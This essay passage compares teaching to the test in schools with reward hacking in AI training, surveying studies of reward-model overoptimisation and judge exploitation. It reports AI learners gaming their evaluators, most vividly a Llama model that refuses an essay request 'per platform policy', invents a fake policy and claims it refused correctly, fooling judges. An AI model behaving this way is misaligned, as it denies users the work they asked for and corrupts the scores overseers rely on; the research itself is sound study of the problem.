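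The counts don't show how many schools narrowed their teaching, because researchers tend to study places where something has changed. Only two of the 49 studies reported no effect. Au also couldn't tell whether many of the changes lasted all year or only for the weeks before the test. But the studies do show that the same kind of pressure can produce opposite changes, and Au attributes much of the difference to the design of the tests.

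Predictability is one part of that design. Ho and Polikoff describe a comparison of 138 pairs of state standards and tests, in which some areas of the standards went untested year after year. In *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) examined results on individual questions in three states and found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests, as one would expect if teachers concentrated on what usually came up. The same pattern could arise if test writers and teachers agreed about which skills were most important, so it is only suggestive evidence of narrowing.

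Schools can also shift effort from some pupils to others. Under No Child Left Behind, a school's rating depended on the percentage of pupils above a pass mark, so it did not rise when a pupil improved greatly but still failed, or when a pupil already well above the mark improved further. *Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) studied Chicago schools after such a system was introduced. It found that the weakest pupils scored no higher in maths or reading, and that the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. In the 2010 version, the gains were concentrated near the pass mark. Other researchers have looked for this pattern in achievement data and not found it. Where it does occur, the average score can rise while the weakest pupils do not improve.

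### A model with two skills

Economists have a general explanation for narrowing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure well. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may work harder, but will also focus more on basic skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication.

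In their model, the worker divides effort among tasks, and the burden on the worker depends on the total effort. The employer can't observe the effort directly. Pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus for each measured result, and every measurement contains some noise. Raising the bonus for one task makes effort on it more rewarding, while effort on the others is as burdensome as before, so the worker shifts effort towards the task with the higher bonus.

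A small example gives an idea of the size of the loss. Suppose a teacher has one unit of effort to divide between two skills, a for the first and b for the second, so a + b = 1. Each skill has diminishing returns, and the two are equally valuable, but the test hardly covers the second:

value = √a + √b

score = √a + 0.2√b

An equal split gives the highest possible value, 1.41, and a score of 0.85. The score is highest where moving a little effort from one skill to the other no longer changes it. There, 1/(2√a) equals 0.2/(2√b), so √b is a fifth of √a, and b is a twenty-fifth of a. At that split, the teacher spends about 96% of the effort on the first skill and 4% on the second. The score rises to 1.02, and the value falls to 1.18.

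Harder work could make up for the loss. Value and score both grow with the square root of total effort, so if the teacher keeps the same lopsided split, total effort must rise by 44% to return the value to its original 1.41. The score is then 1.23, also 44% higher than at the start, although the value has not improved. Any further effort raises the value above its starting level. This is one way that high-stakes testing could narrow teaching, inflate scores and improve education at the same time.

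The loss depends heavily on how much weight the test gives to the second skill:

| Weight of second skill in score | Share of effort it gets | Value | Extra effort needed to restore value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.34 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.18 | 44% |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |

Giving a neglected skill half its proper weight is enough to avoid most of the damage, because the first hour spent on it is worth far more than the fortieth hour spent on a favoured one. If returns did not diminish, so that value was a + b, every split would be equally good and narrowing would do no harm.

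Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay, even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work. This assumes that the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. The harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the case for rewarding the duties that compete with it for the worker's effort. Another solution is to divide the job, for example by making one teacher responsible for basic skills and another for higher-level thinking. The employer can then reward measurable results strongly without drawing effort away from work that is harder to measure.

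### Does the argument apply to AI models?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They imagine a world where many attributes that people value compete for limited resources, and an AI agent whose objective includes only some of those attributes. As the agent optimises, it pushes each missing attribute as low as it can, because this frees resources for the attributes in its objective. Under some conditions, the total value then falls without limit.

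The two-skill example is much milder, because effort on the neglected skill can't go below zero and the value never falls below 1.00. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow attributes to keep getting worse. Neglect can therefore be wasteful or disastrous, depending on whether there is a limit to how bad the neglected quality can get. A chatbot that no longer writes varied poems has lost something limited, while an agent that runs a factory without regard for pollution might keep adding to the damage.

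Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. They assume that an answer has several qualities, that the evaluator covers only some of them, that training works, and that the model has limited resources. The model behaves as if it gave each quality a weight. For a quality that the evaluator covers, that weight is

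λ × (evaluator's weight) + (1 − λ) × (people's weight)

and for any other quality it is only (1 − λ) × (people's weight). The number λ is the extent to which the score, and not people's actual goals, drives the model's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that, with diminishing returns, qualities outside the score never get more than the ideal amount of effort, and normally get less.

The proof is sound, but the theorem alone doesn't establish drift, which is a change over time. The theorem compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. Training could improve every quality and still leave the unscored ones below their ideal level.

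Wang and Huang's method for predicting which qualities will suffer also needs a correction. They state that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever the evaluator gives it less weight than people do, but with a fixed budget, the division of effort depends only on relative weights. Suppose people give two skills a weight of 1 each, while the evaluator gives one a weight of 0.5 and ignores the other. If λ is 0.5, the model behaves as if the weights were 0.75 and 0.5. With the square-root returns of the earlier example, the scored skill gets 69% of the effort, well above the ideal 50%, even though the evaluator undervalues it.

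The proof also relies on a fixed budget, and it isn't obvious what that budget is for a language model. A teacher has a limited number of hours. A model's answer has a limited length, and a developer can do only so much training, but a model can get better at writing code without getting correspondingly worse at French. Developers can also make the model larger or train it for longer. The budget is clearest within a single answer, where words that reassure the user leave less room for a proof.

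For narrowing to do much harm, skills must also compete with one another. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, then a score for accuracy will improve coherence as well. Wang and Huang accept this, but argue that such overlap only reduces the problem as long as some unscored quality is imperfectly correlated with all the scored ones. Most work probably has such a quality, but the remaining loss could be large or trivial, and they report no experiments that would show which.

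The easiest of these assumptions to accept is that evaluators leave things out, and Wang and Huang expect the omissions to grow as models use more tools. A model with 10 tools has 45 possible pairs of tools, and one with 100 has 4,950. If each tool and each pair adds a quality worth checking, there are 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This calculation treats every pair as equally important, but many pairs may hardly matter.

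Wang and Huang go too far when they argue that a single overall score can cover only one dimension of quality. The test in the two-skill example also produces a single number, but the narrowing comes from its weights. A test that scored √a + √b would not cause narrowing.

The original economic argument applies more directly to the companies that build the models. They have budgets and deadlines, and they gain customers and investment when a model does well on public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, distinguishes leaked test questions from a subtler problem, in which a developer who has never seen the questions can still train for the published tasks and neglect others that users need. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the developer already knows what kind to expect. For example,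 they may be mostly in English or multiple-choice.

Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society if it omits some of the tasks that matter. The proof concerns the worst case, and a developer might still do well on the omitted tasks if they draw on the same abilities as the published ones.

### What preference training does to variety

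The fixed-budget assumption does hold exactly for a language model's probabilities. For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so training that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely.

Suppose a model has ten equally good ways to begin a poem and uses each 10% of the time. A reward model gives one of them half a point more than the rest, perhaps because it sounds familiar. The effect on the ideal trained model depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.5, the favoured opening's share rises to 23%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 94%. The poems are as good as they were, but nearly all of them now begin the same way. This loss of variety doesn't lower the score, because the reward model scores each answer separately.

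Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found this kind of loss in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared models trained only on example answers with models also trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences. The preference-trained models coped better with unfamiliar kinds of prompt but gave much less varied answers when the same prompt was repeated.

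In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss of diversity through successive stages of training. They asked several versions of an open model for poems and measured how much the poems differed in meaning. After preference training, the model's poems were only about 24% as diverse as the original model's. Asking for several poems at once, with a probability for each, raised this to about 67%.

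If a different prompt brings the variety back, the model can still produce it, and training has mainly changed its default behavior. A school that stops teaching music for ten years loses more, because its pupils never learn to play. Even so, people who use the model in the ordinary way no longer get the variety.

Less variety isn't always a loss. People who ask for the boiling point of water want the same answer every time, and a model that stops giving wrong answers becomes less varied. Poems are a better test of whether lost variety is harmful, because there are many good ones. So are research ideas, and any task where a person asks for several suggestions in the hope that one will be new.

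Preference training can also weaken abilities that the reward model does not score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, the model got worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Most of these losses shrank when the researchers mixed in some of the ordinary text from the model's original training. This suggests that the old abilities had deteriorated because nothing in the new training maintained them, rather than because the new skills had used up a fixed capacity.

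### Is teaching to a good test good teaching?

Many educators accept that tests change teaching and see this as a reason to write better tests. If an exam requires pupils to plan an experiment, teachers who prepare them for it will have to teach them how. Frederiksen and Collins (1989), in *A Systems Approach to Educational Testing*, made this a standard for judging tests. They called a test systemically valid if using it leads schools to change their teaching in ways that develop the skills it is supposed to measure.

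Language teachers call a test's influence on teaching and learning "washback". In *Validity and Washback in Language Testing* (1996), Samuel Messick argued that good washback is most likely when a test leaves out little of what it is meant to measure and contains few unrelated difficulties. Ideally, exercises for learning the language would be much the same as exercises for passing the test.

This reply is exactly right in the two-skill example when the score gives both skills equal weight, because a teacher who wants the highest score then chooses the split with the highest value. Even a test that gives the neglected skill half its proper weight does little harm. Some of Au's studies fit this account. In states with poorly designed writing exams, teachers taught a mechanical five-paragraph essay, while the document-based questions in New York's history exam encouraged better lessons.

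The most favourable evidence comes from Minnesota. Yeh (2005), in *Limiting the Unintended Consequences of High-Stakes Testing*, interviewed 61 teachers and administrators in four districts, who generally thought the state's tests matched their own goals and didn't force them to drill facts. In a separate survey, 85% of the state's teachers supported the exam that pupils had to pass to finish high school.

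But the pressure in Minnesota was light. More than 99% of pupils eventually passed the exam's maths and reading parts, and at the time neither teachers nor schools faced consequences for the results. The teachers may have been content because the tests were good, or because they had little reason to change their lessons. Yeh also relied on teachers' accounts of their own work, and Ho and Polikoff note that outside observers often find that teaching follows official standards less closely than teachers believe.

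More ambitious tests have had mixed results. Vermont assessed pupils on portfolios of their work, which substantially improved how fourth-grade teachers taught maths, according to research that Yeh reviews. But the scores were too unreliable for most of their intended uses. In Kentucky, 90% of teachers agreed that portfolios made it difficult to cover the regular curriculum. Preparing for a richer task may be more worthwhile, but it takes time away from other things, so it can also cause narrowing.

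Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that scores can become inflated even on a test that matches official standards well, because even a test made up entirely of important questions is only a sample. Ho and Polikoff likewise conclude from this line of research that no test is simply "worth teaching to" as long as it is a predictable sample.

The reply therefore works best when the test covers nearly everything in the target, or when teachers can't predict which part it will cover. Learning the skill must also be the easiest way to raise the score. A typing test meets these conditions fairly well if the target is typing speed. Wang and Huang allow that formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets its specification, might cover every quality of some AI work, though they consider this unrealistic for general tasks. Even a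 program that meets its specification can be too tangled for anyone to maintain.

An imperfect test can also do good when the pupils under most pressure are learning too little. Ho and Polikoff describe a study of Texas high schools in the 1990s by David Deming and colleagues. Schools in danger of a low rating raised their exam scores, and their pupils later completed college more often and earned more at 25. Accountability had a negative effect in higher-performing schools, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the test.

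## How far an AI model's score can outrun its quality

Researchers can pause an AI model's training at any point, collect new answers to the same prompts, and measure both the score and the quality. Researchers who study schools usually compare tests taken years apart and can only guess at what happened in between. For an AI model, quality is harder to measure than the score, because asking people to compare thousands of answers at every stage is expensive.

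### A model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used about 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then steered a language model with one of the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both that model and the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose for a while and then fell.

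They described the gold reward with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the gain in gold reward was

gain = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly later losses reduce it. The researchers chose these formulas because they fitted the data and did not derive them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

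For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks where its slope, 1 − 0.4 log d − 0.4, is zero. This is at log d = 1.5, where d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. The gain falls back to zero at log d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is about 148. The table assumes that the score rises by one point for each unit of d. The real scores also grew roughly in proportion to d at large distances, but no simple formula fitted them well.

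| KL divergence | Gain in score | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.6 |

The model achieves about 85% of the best possible gain in quality by a quarter of the way to the peak, measured by KL divergence. It still keeps almost 80% at three times the peak's KL divergence. But the score is a poor guide to quality long before quality starts to fall. At the peak, 60% of the gain in score reflects no improvement in quality, giving a capture index of 0.6.

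The result is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1. In the experiments, α hardly changed under reinforcement learning, but larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed much more training before quality fell.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall by itself, since choosing from more answers still improved quality in the earlier best-of-sixteen example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to mistakes the reward model makes on answers unlike any it saw in training. Such answers become common as the learner moves away from its starting point.

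In the same experiments, the learner's size and the usual penalty on KL divergence mattered less than one might expect. A learner with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The penalty acted like stopping early, since the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without it.

The gold reward was itself a model's opinion. People might disagree with it, and the experiment couldn't measure that second gap.

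### The same curve in newer models

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a similar experiment on a learner with 0.5 billion parameters. Their training reward model agreed with the gold one on 85.7% of pairs. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the gold reward peaked at 1.20 points above its starting level, at a KL divergence of 27, while the training score had risen by 2.35 points. With GRPO, which compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt, the gold reward peaked at 1.27 points, at a divergence of 39, while the training score had risen by 2.80. The two reward models may use somewhat different scales, so the gap is approximate. Five published remedies all peaked lower than plain PPO, but the paper's own method reached 1.43.

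In both of these experiments the gold reward was another reward model. Mathematics allows a firmer standard, because a program can check the final answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this check at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with a far more capable learner, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school pupils. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained during the experiment. It voted eight times on each solution without seeing the right answer, and the score was the share of votes in favour.

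The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the learner began slightly below that. Training against the judge raised the learner's accuracy to a peak of 72.6%. Further training reversed part of that gain, while the judge's scores for the learner kept rising and its verdicts became less accurate. The same learner reached 77.3% when trained on checked answers instead.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

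Gao and colleagues found that reward models did better with more comparisons, but they had no neat formula for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove two upper limits on the gain in quality.

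The first limit is on how much a learner can gain by moving away from its starting model. If its KL divergence from that model is at most K, it can gain no more than σ√(2K), however good its evaluator is.

The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about any others. Even an evaluator that knew exactly how good those answers were could only pick the best of them, and the best of N random draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. The gain therefore can't exceed

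σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The ceiling grows slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Suppose for simplicity that p is 1. The ceiling is then about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and about 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The amount of movement worth allowing also grows slowly, from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 13. Beyond that, the learner has already used all the information in the comparisons.

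In the theory, quality need not fall at that point. Suppose each answer's score is the best possible estimate of its quality, given the comparisons. Then the average score of the chosen answers equals their average quality, however the learner chooses them, so choosing higher scores can't make quality worse. Quality levels off when the comparisons provide no more information. It falls only if the evaluator's estimates are worse than the best possible ones, for example because it gives high scores to answers it has no good evidence about.

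The experiments support the slow growth. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then picked the answer each reward model scored highest from up to 8,192 per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of answers. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the data for that model don't distinguish it from the predicted curve.

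Aouad and colleagues only selected and reweighted answers that the learner already produced. They did not train the learner, so their experiments don't establish how quickly quality falls under reinforcement learning.

### Twelve pairs of small models

In all the experiments so far, quality rose before anything went wrong, but Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found hardly any rise. Wang used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, that had first been trained on 2,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. A fixed judge then scored each new solution by its confidence that the final answer was right, without seeing the correct answer. The training had no penalty on KL divergence.

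The table shows all twelve pairings of judge and learner. AUC is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Accuracy and acceptance are percentages on 200 problems kept out of training, measured at the start and after 150 steps. Depth measures how far the judge's false-positive rate has risen by late in training, from 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start to 1 if it accepts all of them.

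| Judge | Learner | AUC | Accuracy | Accepted | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 33 to 9 | 68 to 100 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 61 to 43 | 78 to 99 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 33 to 25 | 57 to 91 | 0.816 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 61 to 59 | 69 to 90 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 33 to 33 | 47 to 58 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 61 to 61 | 66 to 78 | 0.414 |
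| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 33 to 11 | 60 to 91 | 0.834 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 61 to 44 | 65 to 93 | 0.802 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 33 to 30 | 60 to 88 | 0.673 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 33 to 2 | 62 to 100 | 0.989 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 33 to 21 | 59 to 94 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 61 to 46.5 | not recorded | 0.980 |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy stayed level or fell, and no pairing's average accuracy was ever more than 4 percentage points above its starting value. In the most extreme case, the smaller learner paired with the OLMo-2 1B judge, the judge ended up accepting almost everything while the learner got 98% of the problems wrong.

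The accepted mistakes look quite ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger learner correctly worked out the three counts as 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge, the best in the study, gave this solution 0.82 out of 1.

To check whether accuracy had stayed flat because the training recipe was too short or too weak, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward and tested both learners on 500 problems. The larger one improved by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller one improved by 2.2 points, which could be chance, and it may have had little to gain from this training under any evaluator. The recipe doesn't explain its losses, though. After 150 steps it still solved 32% of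 the original 200 problems when the reward was correctness, but only 9% under the weakest Qwen2.5 judge.

These accuracy figures are for the answer a model produces when it always picks the most probable next word. In training, models sample words at random according to their probabilities, and the accuracy of those sampled answers did rise in eleven pairings before falling again. For the larger learner with the 3-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 51% to 74%. Wang examined four of the rising cases and found that the learners had mostly become more consistent, giving their most probable answer more often, though that answer was no more likely to be right. A user who samples one answer would still benefit, so whether quality "never rose" depends partly on how one uses the model.

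### Judges that reason before they score

The judges in Wang's experiments gave a verdict without working through the problem first. A natural remedy is a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests, such as essays and advice, where no program can check the answer. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave only a number, while others also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. The researchers then used each judge to train learners with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

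With the judges that gave only a number, most learners eventually got a perfect 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores followed the familiar pattern of rising at first and then falling sharply. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

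The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters appeared to solve the problem. Gold scores rose slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then increased sharply and didn't fall afterward.

Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which had trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. For example, given a prompt for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, the model refused "per platform policy". It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note that the response had correctly refused the task, and an invented policy that banned essays, personal development plans and questions about which habits to change. The gold judge treated the policy as real and gave the refusal a 9.

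These answers are no better, since a person who wanted an essay got a refusal and a fake rule. They scored high on the gold judge because they fooled it as well. The researchers had already instructed the judge to look for answers written to manipulate the score. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but it still worked.

It also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, which compared each model's answers with a baseline model's on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, and 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general questions. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2%, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It achieved those scores with similar tricks, including made-up requirements that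 GPT-4.1 mistook for the user's own.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge must learn from the gold judge's reasoning to produce learners with high gold scores. Reasoning judges without this training agreed with the gold judge almost as well, but their learners' gold scores showed the usual rise and fall. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored 85.9 with the training and 85.1 without it. A judge that gave only a number, but had scoring guidelines written by the gold judge, reached 89.7 and still led to falling gold scores. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was evidently a poor predictor of what would happen in training.

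This probably happened because the judges learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, so a learner that found a way to fool them also fooled the gold judge. Similarly, in the 1991 school study, pupils' preparation worked just as well on the parallel form of the test. A gold reward can reveal drift only if its errors differ from those of the evaluator used in training.

### When quality rises, levels off or never improves

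Quality rises and then falls when the learner has room to improve and the evaluator can at first tell good answers from bad ones, but has flaws that the learner can find with more training. The Gemini experiment met these conditions. With accurate scores, the learner could improve from below 67% to at least 77%, and the judge's scores took it about halfway there. After that, exploiting the judge's errors became easier than learning the mathematics.

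Quality is more likely to level off when something limits the search for the evaluator's errors. Best-of-n selection is limited in this way, because even picking the best of 8,192 answers gives a KL divergence of only about 8. A strong judge can also slow the damage. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, Wang's learners ended at the same accuracy as they started, and the judge still rejected around half of their wrong answers late in training. But a curve may look level only because training stopped too early. In the worked example, the gold reward changes little between KL divergences of 10 and 40, so a run that ended in that range would not show the later fall.

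Quality may never rise if the learner starts out giving many wrong answers and the judge accepts many of them. Wang's smaller learner got about 22% of its sampled answers right in the first ten steps. At the threshold Wang used, the weakest Qwen2.5 judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. On those figures, about two-thirds of the accepted answers were wrong. For the strongest judge, which accepted only 16% of wrong answers, the share was about 40%. These shares are only a rough picture of what training reinforced, because the reward was a graded score, not a yes or no.

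### Is a strong judge enough, or must it be stronger than the learner?

Developers often expect to use current models to judge later, more capable ones. If exploitation depends mainly on how good the judge is, they can measure the judge's quality before training starts. If it depends on how much more capable the judge is than the learner, a judge that works well now may fail with the next model.

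Kenton and colleagues found that an even weaker judge led to faster exploitation. This fits both explanations, because replacing the judge while keeping the same learner changes both the judge's quality and its lead over the learner. Researchers have to vary the learner too to separate the two effects.

Wang's pairings test whether a judge's size lead over the learner gives protection. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge was about six times the size of the smaller learner, while the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger one. If the lead gives protection, the first judge should have taken at least as long as the second to reach a depth of 0.5. It took about 26 steps, and the second took about 90. A second comparison, chosen in advance for the same purpose, gave the same result.

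Across the twelve pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to be exploited less. The rank correlation between AUC and depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the judge's lead in skill and depth was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. This favours the judge's own quality as the explanation, but the correlations are too uncertain to rule out its lead in skill. The true uncertainty is also larger than these intervals suggest, because the pairings share judges and learners.

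Size alone is a poor measure of a judge's quality. Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to exploit, but judges of similar size differed widely between families. With the smaller learner, the depth was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge.

The OpenAI study also points to the evaluator's quality, since the larger learner's gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, but it compared only two learners. None of these studies tested a series of increasingly capable learners that were all much more capable than the same judge. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its learner, and it solved about as many problems as the learner, so it wasn't really weaker.

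A judge much larger than the model it grades can still be fooled. The Llama model that invented policies had 8 billion parameters, and its answers fooled a gold judge about fifteen times its size.

### How far results from small models carry

Quality rose and then fell in GPT-3 models in 2022 and again in a Gemini 2.5 model in 2026, with different training methods and measures of quality. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to very small models. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement, so a peak at a KL divergence of 27 in one experiment can't be used as a safe limit in another.

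Wang's results may be too pessimistic for larger models. The learners may have failed to improve at all partly because they were weak and the training recipe was short. A learner that barely improves even with perfect scores has little to gain from an imperfect judge, whereas the Gemini model gained about six percentage points before its accuracy fell.

In another way, small models may make the problem look too mild. Gao and colleagues warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that were. The invented policies look more like manipulation than the wrong sum does. They became common only after hundreds of steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed them.

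These researchers could find the best moment to stop because they had checked answers or a gold reward. Developers training a model for open-ended work may have neither, and they can't find that moment from the training score, because it rises both before and after quality peaks.

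## Which of an evaluator's errors a model learns to exploit

Developers who can't tell when quality has peaked could still look for the evaluator's errors before training begins. There are usually too many to fix, but most never matter. Training amplifies an error only if the learner sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it and the evaluator scores that answer above the learner's other answers.

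Both conditions follow from exponential tilting. In the earlier poem example, with β at 0.5, a half-point bonus raised one opening's share from 10% to 23%. Without the bonus, the share would have stayed at 10%, however bad the opening was. If the model had started out using it in only one poem in 10,000, the same bonus would have raised that to fewer than three in 10,000. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that under light steering, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. Under heavy steering, a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh the average.

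Training can make an error more common even when the evaluator scores correct work higher. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scored camera images of each attempt. At the start, the robot succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the upper drawer in 14%. Most of the other attempts made little progress. The reward model gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9, since both outcomes replaced attempts that scored much lower. When the robot was instead rewarded for completing the task, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed.

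This flaw did not show in the usual measure of accuracy, the reward model's AUC for telling successes from failures, which was 0.85 because most failures were easy to recognise. Its AUC for telling the right drawer from the wrong one was 0.54, close to guessing. In nine sets of training runs, Luo and colleagues compared the scores of wrong-object attempts with those of the attempts these could replace. From this comparison they correctly predicted in all nine whether the error would grow, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

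How fast an error grows depends on how common it is. In the simplest case that Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse, the push that training gives an answer is

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Training pushes the learner toward an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times how far it scores above average. An answer given 20% of the time that scores 0.2 above average gets a push of 0.04. An answer given 1% of the time gets a push of only 0.01, even if it scores 1 point above average. Wrong scores for very rare answers therefore have little effect, and so do wrong scores that still leave a bad answer below average. Some errors even help, because a common, mediocre answer can keep the learner from moving to a rare, excellent one. An evaluator that scores the mediocre answer too low may therefore speed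 up improvement.

Random errors are less dangerous because no behaviour reliably benefits from them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs. Each time a problem came up, they randomly decided whether to reverse the test results for all of the model's answers to it. With 20% of the results reversed, the final programs did less than one percentage point worse when tested without reversals, and with 30% about two points worse, though the uncertainty allows somewhat larger losses. If a fraction p of the results is reversed, the average signal keeps its direction but falls to 1 − 2p of its normal strength, or 60% when p is 20%.

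When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge, the best result fell from 90% to 70% with a 4-billion-parameter judge and to 87% with a 30-billion-parameter one. They ran each judge only once, and the judges also differed in overall accuracy, so these runs don't isolate the effect of systematic errors. But a developer can't predict how much damage to expect from an error rate alone.

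### Measuring the unearned part of a score

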